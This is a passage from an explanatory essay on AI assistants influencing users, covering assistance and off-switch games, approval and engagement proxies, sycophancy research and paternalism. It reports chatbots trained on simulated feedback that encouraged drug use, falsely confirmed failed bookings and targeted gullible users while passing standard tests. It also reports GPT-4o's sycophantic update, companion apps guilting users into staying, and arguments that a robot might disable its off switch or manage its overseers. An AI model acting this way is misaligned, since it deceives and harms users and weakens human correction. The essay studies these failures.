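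Suppose both computers on offer today have ordinary processors. An accurate display would reveal only which brand the user likes. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, the user's choice reveals the preference that matters. The example gives 1 point for a favoured computer today and 10 for the favoured type later. If the assistant would otherwise have to guess the type at even odds, the average scores are:

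| What happens | Today | Later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate display, user picks a brand | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| False display, user picks a type | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| User states the preferred type | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The false display lowers today's score by half a point because the user chooses by a meaningless label and gets the favoured brand only half the time.

In another optimal pair of policies, the assistant doesn't interfere. The user could choose the first computer to mean "I prefer graphics chips" and the second to mean the opposite, whatever the brands. This also scores 10.5, but Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible because the two players would need to have agreed on the code and the user would have to ignore the actual choice on offer. The motive to interfere therefore disappears if the user plays optimally, which includes using such codes, or can simply state their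 preferences. Stating them is the best option in the table as long as doing so lowers the score by less than half a point. An assistant that asked about each of hundreds of small decisions might quickly exceed that limit.

### Making a decision easier

The third reason is that people make mistakes. For example, a user has to run a command with one of two settings. The worse setting is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. The assistant can show the user the full manual, which lists the value of each setting, or a short summary, which only identifies the better one. After reading the summary, the user expects the better setting to be worth 4.

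A perfect decision-maker would average 4 either way. Emmons and colleagues instead assume that the user makes more mistakes when less seems to be at stake:

```
probability of choosing the better setting = e^(βd) / (e^(βd) + 1)

d = how much better the user expects it to be
β = how reliably the user chooses
```

With β = 1, the results are:

| What the user reads | d | Chooses correctly | Average score |
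|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The two manual cases average 3.86, so the summary does slightly better. The researchers attribute this to the manual being more complicated and easier to misread, but nothing in the formula represents length or difficulty. The manual does worse because a user who learns that the choice hardly matters becomes careless.

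The result also reverses for people who make many more errors. If β is 0.1, the manual scores 2.60 and the summary 2.39, because someone who is close to guessing does noticeably better when they learn that the stakes are high. Emmons and colleagues prove that, in a single decision, withholding information never helps a person whose β is low enough if the assistant's only reason for withholding it is to reduce errors.

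The situation is different when the assistant knows something the human doesn't. The researchers simulated a game with five products, each worth the sum of two qualities drawn at random between 0 and 1. The human sees one quality of every product, and the assistant sees the other quality of some products. The assistant can hide products before the human chooses.

Suppose the assistant sees the quality of two products. A human who chooses at random averages 1.00 when the assistant hides nothing and 1.21 when it hides four, which leaves no choice. A human who always picks the best-looking product averages 1.33 when the assistant hides nothing, 1.35 when it hides one and 1.21 when it hides four. So an assistant that shares the human's goals completely does best by choosing for an unreliable human and hiding one product from a reliable one.

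These are toy models, and Emmons and colleagues say their account of human error still needs testing on people. But the models do show that shared goals are not enough to remove the reward for influence.

### Interference or deception?

Emmons and colleagues say "interference" rather than "deception" because a human who knows the assistant's policy can still have calibrated beliefs, meaning that things they consider 70% likely happen 70% of the time. A user who knows that the cluster display is sometimes false will treat "graphics machine" as only a possibility. Interference makes that user less certain, but not wrong on average. The same is true of a user who is unsure of the policy but has calibrated expectations about it.

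The word is reasonable for the mathematics, but whether it fits depends on what the human knows, and few people could describe the policy of the software they use. A user who believed the label would believe something false because the assistant had arranged it. Most people would call that deception, even if the user got a better computer the next week.

### Experts who spare people's feelings

In these examples, information matters only because it affects decisions, but it can also hurt people directly. Caplin and Leahy (2004), in *The supply of information by a concerned expert*, asked how much a benevolent policy maker should tell a citizen whose beliefs affect their own wellbeing. They showed that a standard utility function, inferred from people's choices, can't answer the question.

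Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, give an example that shows the trade-off. Someone has to guess whether a statement is true, and thinks it is with probability p. Their uncertainty is p(1 − p), and with the best possible guess this is also their average penalty for error. If they also enjoy uncertainty at a rate of k, their wellbeing is

k × p(1 − p) − p(1 − p) = (k − 1) × p(1 − p)

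Telling them the truth brings this to 0. If p is one half and k is 3, silence leaves them at 0.5, so a kind expert says nothing. If p is the same but k is 0.5, silence leaves them at −0.125, so the expert should tell them everything.

Many people dislike some kinds of information but need it to decide well. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that when someone always finds information unpleasant in itself, the expert can do as well as possible by just recommending an action. A doctor, for instance, can name the treatment without going through the probabilities. The 2018 version of their paper adds that someone struggling with temptation "should not know what he is missing". For example, news about investment returns helps a person trying to save money, but news about the weather at a beach resort may only make saving harder.

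Hiding bad news is harder, because a patient who hears good news whenever there is any will take silence as bad news. In Lipnowski and Mathevet's model, the doctor's best policy is sometimes to recommend drastic measures, such as never smoking again, to healthy patients, so that the recommendation doesn't prove that a patient is ill.

That policy works only if the doctor commits to it in advance. In *Emotional Agency* (2006), Kőszegi examined what happens without that commitment when doctor and patient have identical interests and the doctor can't prove what the doctor knows. A doctor treating an advanced cancer may recommend fighting it, even though comfort care would be better, because the recommendation gives the patient hope. But patients know that doctors do this, so they discount the advice. On average, their hopes still match their real prospects, which are now worse because some patients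 get the wrong treatment. As the doctor gives more weight to patients' feelings, both their health and their feelings get worse.

The doctor example supports the argument more strongly than the CUDA example. The doctor's objective is exactly the patient's wellbeing, and it rewards influence in each case, yet patients as a group end up worse off.

Other assumptions favour full disclosure. Kőszegi generalises Caplin and Leahy's result that an expert reveals everything if they can prove what they know and everyone knows they are informed, because listeners would take silence as bad news. If listeners think the expert might know nothing, the expert can hide bad news by staying silent. *Inform and persuade* (2026) considers listeners who overlook relevant facts or update their beliefs irrationally, and finds that better information can harm them but that full disclosure is still the best policy.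 Irrationality alone is therefore not always a reason to withhold information. Whether withholding it for someone's good is justified is a separate question for the ethics of paternalism.

### Letting the person overrule the assistant

An assistant can share a person's goals without knowing what they are, and this uncertainty can benefit the person. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a robot considering an action worth U to a human. Only the human knows U. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

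Suppose U is 10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because a rational human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. In general, the robot's gain from waiting over its next best option is the smaller of two amounts:

```
E[U | U > 0]  × P(U > 0)      the gain over switching itself off
E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)      the gain over acting at once
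```

In the example these are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is never negative when the human is rational, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether U is good or bad. The robot has a reason to keep the switch working because it can learn something about U from the human's decision. It would have no such reason if the switch could only be tripped at random, for example by lightning.

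The argument weakens if the human makes mistakes. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, which beats acting at once only when e is below one third. If the robot is 98% sure that the action is good, waiting is better only when e is below about 4%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has the right destination and the toddler can't judge its driving, so an off switch would be a bad idea.

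The researchers found that an overconfident robot is hard to correct, but programming it to have too much doubt makes it ineffective. They also assumed that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. If the robot could learn U in some other way, it might do better to disable the switch, learn U, and then decide for itself.

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files, and the payoff from running it depends on the user's operating system:

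| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations of version and code type are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0. The user knows only the version, and the assistant knows only the type of code. If the assistant always asks, the user's best policy is to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, which scores 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to 7/4. The optimal assistant therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the user is perfectly rational and shares its goals.

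Telling the user which type of code it has would be better still, because the user could then make every decision correctly, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it observes can always defer without loss. But partial improvements can make the optimal assistant defer less often. In some of their games, this happens when the user gets more information or the assistant can send one more message. They also assume that asking carries no penalty, an assumption the original result also depends on.

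A person's ability to correct an assistant also depends on how it interprets what they do. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. At one point, shape A needs the next block at the side, while shape B can take it at the side or on top. The person wants A and puts a block at the side. A robot that assumes the person chooses moves as if working alone considers this move at most twice as likely under A as under B. If the robot initially gave A a probability of b, its updated probability is at most 2b/(1 + b). Starting from 0.3, that is at most 0.46, so the robot still considers B more likely and finishes B. A block on top would also have led to B, so the person had no move that would result in A.

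The robot can avoid this by treating the move as a deliberate signal. Someone who wanted B could have shown it clearly by placing the block on top, so a block at the side means they want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in a certain class of games, a robot that interprets people's actions this way learns their goal in one step, whatever it believed at first.

All these reasons to defer apply only if the assistant expects that being overruled could teach it something or catch its mistakes. Clark (2026) argues in *The Veto Variable* that a system that treats its welfare goal as settled can have an incentive to manage the people who can overrule it, even if the goal is correct.

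## User approval and engagement as stand-ins for welfare

In assistance games, the assistant receives the human's actual payoff. A real chatbot can't be rewarded this way, because its developer doesn't know how well a conversation served the user, and often the user doesn't either. Developers instead train on proxies such as thumbs-up ratings, and judge their products partly by how much people use them.

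Even a perfect measure of welfare rewards a system for changing people in ways that raise their welfare. A proxy such as user approval also rewards it for changing the measurement, for example by flattering or misleading whoever gives the rating.

### Two ways to earn a higher rating

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. This table uses invented numbers on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Reply | User's welfare | User's rating | Rating minus welfare |
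|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral summary | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Frank criticism | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Praise | 4 | 8 | 4 |

A perfect measure of welfare would score the criticism highest, because it helps the user by getting them to change the plan. This is influence, though few people would object to it. The user's own rating is highest for the praise, which leaves them worse off than the bland summary would.

How much damage the proxy does depends on how its errors relate to welfare. Let W be welfare, e the error and R = W + e the rating. If a straight line describes the relationship between ratings and welfare, each extra point of rating brings an average of

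(Var(W) + Cov(W, e)) / Var(R)

points of welfare. Var measures how widely a quantity varies, and Cov is positive when two quantities tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. If the error is unrelated to welfare and varies just as much, the result is one half, so half of any improvement in ratings is real. The result turns negative when the replies that earn the most undeserved approval are harmful enough. From then on, higher ratings mean lower welfare.

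Using approval to measure welfare probably introduces little error when someone asks for a spreadsheet formula, because they can see at once whether it works. The error can be larger when someone asks whether to leave their job, since they can't check the answer for months. They also rate the advice after it has affected them, so the rating has the same weakness as judging an influence by the preferences a person ends up with.

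### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested whether a language model would learn to exploit such errors. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the chatbot to produce more of what the simulated users liked, collected new conversations with the updated version, and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

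They used four settings:

| Setting | What tended to earn a thumbs-up | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| A user wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the idea | Encourage it |
| A booking tool fails where the user can't see it | No mention of the error | Claim success, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A good experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
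| A user asks a question that reveals their politics | Agreement | Agree, however extreme the view |

The false booking confirmation is purely a measurement error, because the user has no ticket and only the rating has improved. The smoking example combines both pressures, since the chatbot changed what the user did and the user rated it more highly because the simulated experience was pleasant. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that this setting is unrealistic.

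The experiment can't show that real people would reward such replies, because the researchers built the reward into the simulation. It does give strong evidence that a system will learn the influence its objective rewards. The original model behaved well in nearly all the settings, and training could produce new behaviour only through random variation in its replies, yet harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, several times the size of the original model.

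Most people wouldn't thank a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs. In a further test, only some users in the first setting gave ratings that the chatbot could exploit. Their background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others seemed independent. Even when just 2% of users were exploitable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the rest sound advice.

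Suppose 98% of users give 1 for sound advice and 0 for harmful encouragement, and the other 2% do the reverse. Sound advice for everyone averages 0.98, and harmful encouragement for everyone averages 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can give each the response it rates highly and average 1. The improvement is tiny, but the score includes no penalty for the harmful encouragement. The chatbot still learned to target the 2% when the researchers replaced the hint of gullibility with other cues.

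Targeting also makes the problem hard to notice. Williams and colleagues ran standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). The trained models often scored about the same as the original model, and the differences vanished when 2% of users were exploitable.

### Attempts to fix it

The researchers first mixed ordinary safety data into the training. Even when safety data made up three quarters of the total, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though it improved the models' scores on the standard tests. A developer who relied on those scores would have thought the problem was shrinking.

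A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then removed harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about successful bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead. A filter can miss this tactic because asking someone whether they really want to visit New York in this weather looks harmless.

When the researchers gave a trained chatbot a private space to reason before it replied, it almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's wellbeing. It had learned this without any training on the reasoning itself. A chatbot's stated concern for a user is therefore poor evidence that the user is benefiting. The written reasoning doesn't prove intent, though, because it may not reflect what produced the reply.

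Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps, expecting longer horizons to make manipulation worse, but the training was too unstable to show whether they did. They did not test real users, but they cite work by Wen and colleagues from about the same time, in which training on human feedback led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions.

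### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April 2025. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

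OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

The business plan shows how small changes can add up to a sudden one. Suppose the main signal measures welfare perfectly, and ratings have a weight of k in the combined score, between 0 and 1:

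```
frank criticism   7(1 − k) + 6k = 7 − k
praise            4(1 − k) + 8k = 4 + 4k
```

Praise scores higher once k exceeds 0.6. Raising k from 0.3 to 0.5 would therefore leave the best reply unchanged, but raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 would make praise the best reply. This is only an analogy, since OpenAI didn't publish its weights. The company also called its explanation an early assessment, and because the update combined several changes, outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

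OpenAI's tests missed the problem partly because they, like the training, relied on user approval. The company tried the update on a small group of users and saw good results on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage. A model trained to win approval should do well on a test that counts approval. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release and went with the positive signals from users.

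After the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics are good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions. It also planned to let some users try certain updates early and give feedback. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". These changes make a bad result easier to catch, but they don't remove users' ratings from training. OpenAI still describes those ratings as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

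Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gather more recent evidence that such problems outlasted the update. They cite work showing that models endorse questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do. A 2026 paper in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic models make people less willing to act for others' benefit and more dependent on the model. Another study found that people readily follow personal advice from AI, but that following it doesn't improve their wellbeing. This research predates the models in use at the end of 2026, so it is better evidence of what flattery does to people than of how often current assistants flatter them.

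### Staying after goodbye

Engagement can be an even looser stand-in for welfare than approval is. People at least give a thumbs-up on purpose, whereas they may stay in a conversation they aren't enjoying.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends, partners or confidants. Users often say goodbye to the chatbot, which lets the app detect when they are about to leave. In three sets of real conversations, between 11% and 23% contained a farewell, and among the longest conversations the share passed half.

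In one study, GPT-4o played users who chatted with six popular apps for four exchanges and then said goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app's reply used an emotional tactic to hold the user's attention. Some replies tried to make the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and others hinted at a secret or a selfie the user would miss.

In experiments with 3,300 US adults, replies meant to keep users from leaving increased engagement after users said goodbye by up to 14 times. The study attributed the effect to curiosity and anger at being pressured, not to enjoyment. This is a clear case of engagement rising for reasons that have little to do with welfare.

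The same tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and speak badly of it. Scoring an app on the length of each session still rewards these tactics. Scoring it on total use over several years could discourage this kind of manipulation because, by the participation calculation, even a small rise in the chance of quitting can outweigh a few extra minutes today.

The audit doesn't show where the tactics came from. A designer may have written them into a character's instructions, training on engagement may have produced them, or the model may have copied how clingy people talk in fiction. The companies have an incentive to use these tactics because they earn money from engagement, but that incentive may not be the cause.

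Over time, how much people want to use something can also diverge from how much they like it. *When the market asks no price* reports an experiment by Kirk and colleagues in which 23.4% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. A score based on return visits would count these people as successes.

### Heavy users and lonely users

It is harder to establish whether using chatbots more makes people's lives better or worse, because lonely people may use chatbots more even if chatbots didn't make them lonely. Two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in March 2025 show this difficulty.

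In the first, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues used automated classifiers to look for emotional content in more than 3 million conversations. They also surveyed 4,076 users, some chosen at random and others from the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Most conversations contained little emotional content, and a small group of users accounted for much of it. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint summary with MIT, warns that effects on such a small group may disappear in averages across the platform. Averages hid the effects on the exploitable 2% in the same way, on a smaller scale.

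In the second study, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The numbers below are regression coefficients, which estimate how each factor relates to the outcome with the others held fixed. Negative numbers mean less loneliness or less emotional dependence on the chatbot.

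| Comparison | Assigned at random? | Loneliness | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice rather than text | Yes | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| Engaging voice rather than text | Yes | −0.03 | −0.11 |
| Personal rather than open-ended topics | Yes | +0.03 | −0.06 |
| More time each day | No | +0.03 | +0.10 |

The last row attracted the most concern, but it shows only a correlation. People chose how long to talk, so those who were becoming lonelier may have talked more. The other rows are stronger evidence of cause and effect, though they adjust for time spent, which the assigned version affected. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether people would have been less lonely without one.

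Comparing the engaging voice with text is the most useful way to judge engagement as a proxy for welfare. People spent an average of 6.16 minutes a day with the voice and 4.35 with text, about 40% more, yet after adjustment for time spent, they ended the trial slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. So a design that holds people's attention for longer doesn't have to leave them worse off. But the advantages of voice shrank or disappeared among heavier users, and people would probably use a commercial product for more than six minutes a day.

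### Companions and wellbeing

A larger survey seems at first to suggest the opposite. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 US adults who used the companion service Character.AI, 237 of whom also shared their chat histories. Nature Human Behaviour published the study in August 2026. People who said they used the service mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users (β = −0.48). People with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give that reason.

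However, heavier use overall went with higher wellbeing. The measure of intensity combines time spent on the chatbots and emotional connection to them. When the analysis lets this relationship differ between groups, the slope is 0.30 for people who came mainly for reasons other than companionship and −0.01 (0.30 − 0.31) for companionship users. So the heaviest companionship users were no worse off than the lightest ones, but they lacked the higher wellbeing that went with heavy use in everyone else.

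Willingness to share personal matters with the chatbot shows a more worrying pattern, with a slope of 0.08 for other users and −0.30 (0.08 − 0.38) for companionship users. But these contrasts appeared only when the researchers identified companionship users by their main reason for using the service. Neither contrast was significant when they used people's own descriptions of their relationship with the chatbot.

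Stanford (2026) reported that opening up to chatbots "made some people feel not better but worse". The study can't support this causal claim because it measured people only once. Distress may lead people both to confide more and to feel worse. The researchers acknowledge that they can't establish causation.

Studies that follow people over time provide slightly better evidence. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed Character.AI users twice and found that sustained companionship predicted less contact with people and, through that, lower wellbeing. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which loneliness preceded companionship use, which in turn preceded greater loneliness. However, chatbot use didn't predict a later decline in social connection, and the researchers urged caution about the whole analysis.

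### Taking the chatbot away

The best causal evidence comes from experiments that change whether people use a chatbot. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after they went back to using AI (β = −0.16, p = 0.02). They also saw more people in person and spent more time socialising.

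Most participants (84.4%) said they used AI most often for productivity, rather than companionship. During the two weeks, some asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from a chatbot. An assistant could therefore answer every question honestly and well and still leave its users a little lonelier, because they no longer ask colleagues for help. Ratings of its answers wouldn't reflect that lost contact.

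The effects are modest, and participants knew which group they were in, which can affect answers to questions about loneliness. The experiment also doesn't compare the value of company with that of whatever the AI had been doing for people at work. Still, the experiment is better evidence of harm than the correlation with heavy use.

In another experiment, psychologists assigned nearly 300 first-year students to text a fellow student, chat with a supportive AI companion, or write one sentence a day in a journal. SmarterArticles' *No Better Than a Notebook* (2026) reports that after two weeks only the students who texted a person were less lonely, and the companion did no better than the journal. This is evidence against the claim that companions cure loneliness, but it doesn't show that they cause loneliness.

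### Attachment, addiction or just a habit

In a review published in late 2026, Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues challenged the more alarming descriptions of these relationships. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found meaningful bonds but no proof of true attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction (described in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*).

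The reviewers used strict definitions. Psychological attachment means wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, relying on them as a base for exploring the world, and suffering when separated. Addiction means losing control over a habit, letting it crowd out the rest of life, or continuing it despite real harm. Someone who chats with a companion every night because it is pleasant doesn't meet either definition.

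*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* notes that scales of "AI dependence" may not distinguish emotional dependence from reliance on a useful tool. A person who would struggle to work without a chatbot isn't necessarily emotionally dependent on it.

Other researchers think AI companions can inspire unusually strong attachment. An article from Harvard calls them "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available and rarely reject anyone. It reports a study in which users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI companion than to anyone except a family member. However, closeness is only part of what the reviewers mean by attachment.

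The review covered work only up to 2025, and its authors had lost the detailed records of their original search, so they don't claim to have found every relevant study. More importantly, a tool can harm people who aren't addicted to it. People in the two-week experiment became less lonely when they gave up a tool that most of them used for work, and that finding holds whether or not they had been attached to it.

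### Training for long-term wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues argue that developers should offer at least one mode that they train and test for long-term wellbeing instead of immediate approval. Users would opt in and choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks a problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and users could always overrule it.

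In one example, someone keeps asking a chatbot for reassurance about a romantic interest who sends mixed signals. "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true. But if the chatbot says it every few days for weeks, the user puts off facing the situation, and ratings of individual replies won't capture this.

They suggest three kinds of training signal, each requiring more resources than the last. The first comes from scoring each reply for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty. The second comes from a model trained to predict the outcome from part of a conversation. The third comes from collecting outcomes over time and comparing whole conversations by whether people ended up with less regret or a clearer view.

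The first two are still proxies, which a system could learn to exploit. For example, it could keep inviting users to see the other person's side, whether or not that helped. The third is harder to fake. Someone who put their savings into a bad business plan will probably know within a year that the praise for it was worthless. So the proposal would reduce the pressure to flatter, especially where users eventually find out they were wrong.

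A longer horizon would also increase the pressure to influence the user, because it favours lasting changes in a person. A coach scored on the user's regret six weeks later can reduce that regret by helping the user ask a romantic interest a direct question, or by persuading the user that they never cared much about this person. Persuading the user may be easier.

| What the developer scores | Reward for misleading the rater | Reward for lasting change in the person |
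|---|---|---|
| A thumbs-up after each reply | Strong | Weak |
| A survey some weeks later | Weaker | Stronger |
| A perfect measure of welfare over many years | None | Strongest |

Potential-based shaping makes long-term outcomes easier to learn from but leaves the incentives to influence users unchanged. It gives the system extra rewards during a conversation, based on changes in a prediction of how the conversation will end. In the simplest version, the prediction counts as 0 once the conversation is over. If the predictions are 4, then 6, then 5, the extra rewards are +2, −1 and finally −5, which add up to −4. The total is always the negative of the starting prediction, so no reply can change it. The best policy therefore stays the same, including any influence on the user that it involves.

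In response to the objection about paternalism, Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels can steer people even in a mode they chose. Their main protection is the user's right to overrule the coach. This helps, but a coach may score higher by discouraging users from overruling it, as may other assistants that people can overrule. A coach with this much influence may also need something like the fiduciary duties of a doctor or trustee, which is a question for the ethics of paternalism.

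Critics also worry that long-term measurement would be noisy and intrusive. Anderson and colleagues reply that any follow-up should be voluntary and collect as little as possible, and that today's products already shape people's lives through measures that nobody audits. That is a fair reply about privacy, but people whom a coach has driven away are unlikely to fill in voluntary surveys.

The most promising part of the proposal is that it would first use the follow-ups to evaluate models, and would use them for training only after researchers have validated them. Psychologists developed questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale using answers that no system was optimized to raise. If developers use such a questionnaire only to check a finished model, the model hasn't been trained to raise the answers. Using the results to choose which version to release would create some pressure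 toward models that raise the answers, though much less than training on the results directly.

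## Paternalism, nudging and manipulation

A coach that expects its user to regret a decision can say so once, bring it up every evening, make the better option the default, or withhold facts that favour the worse one. An objective that counts only long-term wellbeing ranks these methods by their results. Most people also care about the methods themselves, and would accept only some of them from a friend.

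### Interfering for someone's own good

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* entry, proposes three conditions for paternalism. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing or omitting something if

1. this interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X does it without Y's consent, and
3. X does it only because X believes it will improve Y's welfare or otherwise promote Y's good.

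Threats, lies and withholding information that someone has a right to are clear cases of interference. The second condition can hold even if Y never objects, since people haven't consented to something they don't know is happening. If Alice has asked an assistant to refuse to order her a burger, it has her consent to refuse, at least until she withdraws the request. But an assistant that falsely tells her the restaurant has closed is acting paternalistically.

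People who think paternalism is sometimes justified disagree about when. A soft paternalist would stop someone from crossing an unsafe bridge only long enough to find out whether they know about the danger, while a hard paternalist would sometimes stop them even if they know. Dworkin also separates interference with people's means from interference with their ends. A weak paternalist would make motorcyclists wear helmets if they value safety above comfort but misjudge the risk, while a strong paternalist would also require helmets for riders who care more about the wind in their hair than about safety. An app that scores users by its developer's idea of a good life encourages strong paternalism, while one that scores them by their own goals encourages only the weak kind.

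### Mill's objection

John Stuart Mill made the classic case against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. Mill wrote that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant".

Part of this case is practical. People usually care more about their own lives than anyone else does, and they know far more about their own feelings and circumstances. Outsiders have to rely on general assumptions, which may be false or may not fit the person. Mill thought that when the public interferes in someone's private life, it will probably interfere wrongly.

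The utilitarian argument that people know their own interests best is a good one against interference by a Victorian parliament. It is weaker against a companion app that has read someone's messages for five years, because the app might predict better than its user whether the user will regret a purchase. Dworkin's *Paternalism* argues that such arguments can establish only a presumption against interference.

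Mill also argued that a person's way of living is best "because it is his own mode", so a person's own choice has some value regardless of who knows best. A developer who agrees could add autonomy to the system's score. But the system could then trade autonomy against everything else in the score, and a large enough gain in health would justify a lie. Someone who thinks people have a right to make their own decisions would want to limit what the system may do, however high the score.

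Mill thought we should offer others advice and encouragement, and even press it on them, as long as they make the final decision. The walking app's nagging passes this test if the user can ignore it. Exaggerating to frighten patients into taking their tablets fails, because Mill counted falsehood among the wrongs people do to each other.

### The argument for nudging

The best-known modern defence of mild paternalism is *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (2003), by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler, who later wrote the book *Nudge*.

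1. People make predictable mistakes.
2. Someone has to arrange the options that people choose from, and the arrangement affects what they choose.
3. An arrangement that leaves people better off, as judged by themselves, is better than a random or harmful one.

So planners should look for the arrangement that leaves people better off, and let anyone who disagrees opt out.

Sunstein and Thaler define mistakes as decisions that people would change if they had complete information, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower. For example, patients are far more likely to agree to an operation if they hear that 90% of patients are alive after five years than if they hear that 10% are dead, even though both statements give the same information.

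Sunstein and Thaler illustrate the second premise with a cafeteria whose customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. The director could put the most beneficial food first, order the food at random, try to make the customers as fat as possible, or give people what they would have chosen on their own. They doubt that anyone would defend the random or the harmful order. The last option sounds more respectful, but it is hard to do if people's choices depend on the order.

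A nudge, in Sunstein and Thaler's sense, is a way of arranging options that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or significantly changing economic incentives. Many nudges don't meet Dworkin's first condition for paternalism, which is interference with liberty. A warning label on a cigarette packet, for instance, doesn't interfere with anyone's liberty. Sunstein and Thaler, however, call any policy paternalistic if it tries to influence people's choices to make them better off, and Dworkin remarks that "benevolence" would do just as well. In this broad sense, a system that influences people in order to meet a benevolent objective is always paternalistic.

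It follows from the second premise that a cafeteria needs some order and a chatbot needs some wording, but not that either needs the version that changes behaviour most. A developer can write a clear answer without testing a thousand phrasings on users and keeping the most effective one. Sunstein and Thaler could reply that once a planner knows how the arrangement affects people, ignoring the effect is also a choice. That is fair when the planner already has the knowledge, but it doesn't oblige anyone to look for more ways to influence people.

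### Automatic enrolment in pensions

Retirement saving is the standard example of successful nudging. In the United States, many employers offer a 401(k), a savings plan that takes contributions from an employee's pay. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2000) studied a large health care and insurance company that changed its default in April 1998. Instead of requiring new employees to sign up, the company began enrolling them automatically at 3% of pay unless they opted out.

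The table compares employees hired in the year before the change with those hired in the year after it. Both groups had been at the company for 3 to 15 months when they were compared. The last row is approximate because it multiplies the share who joined by their average contribution.

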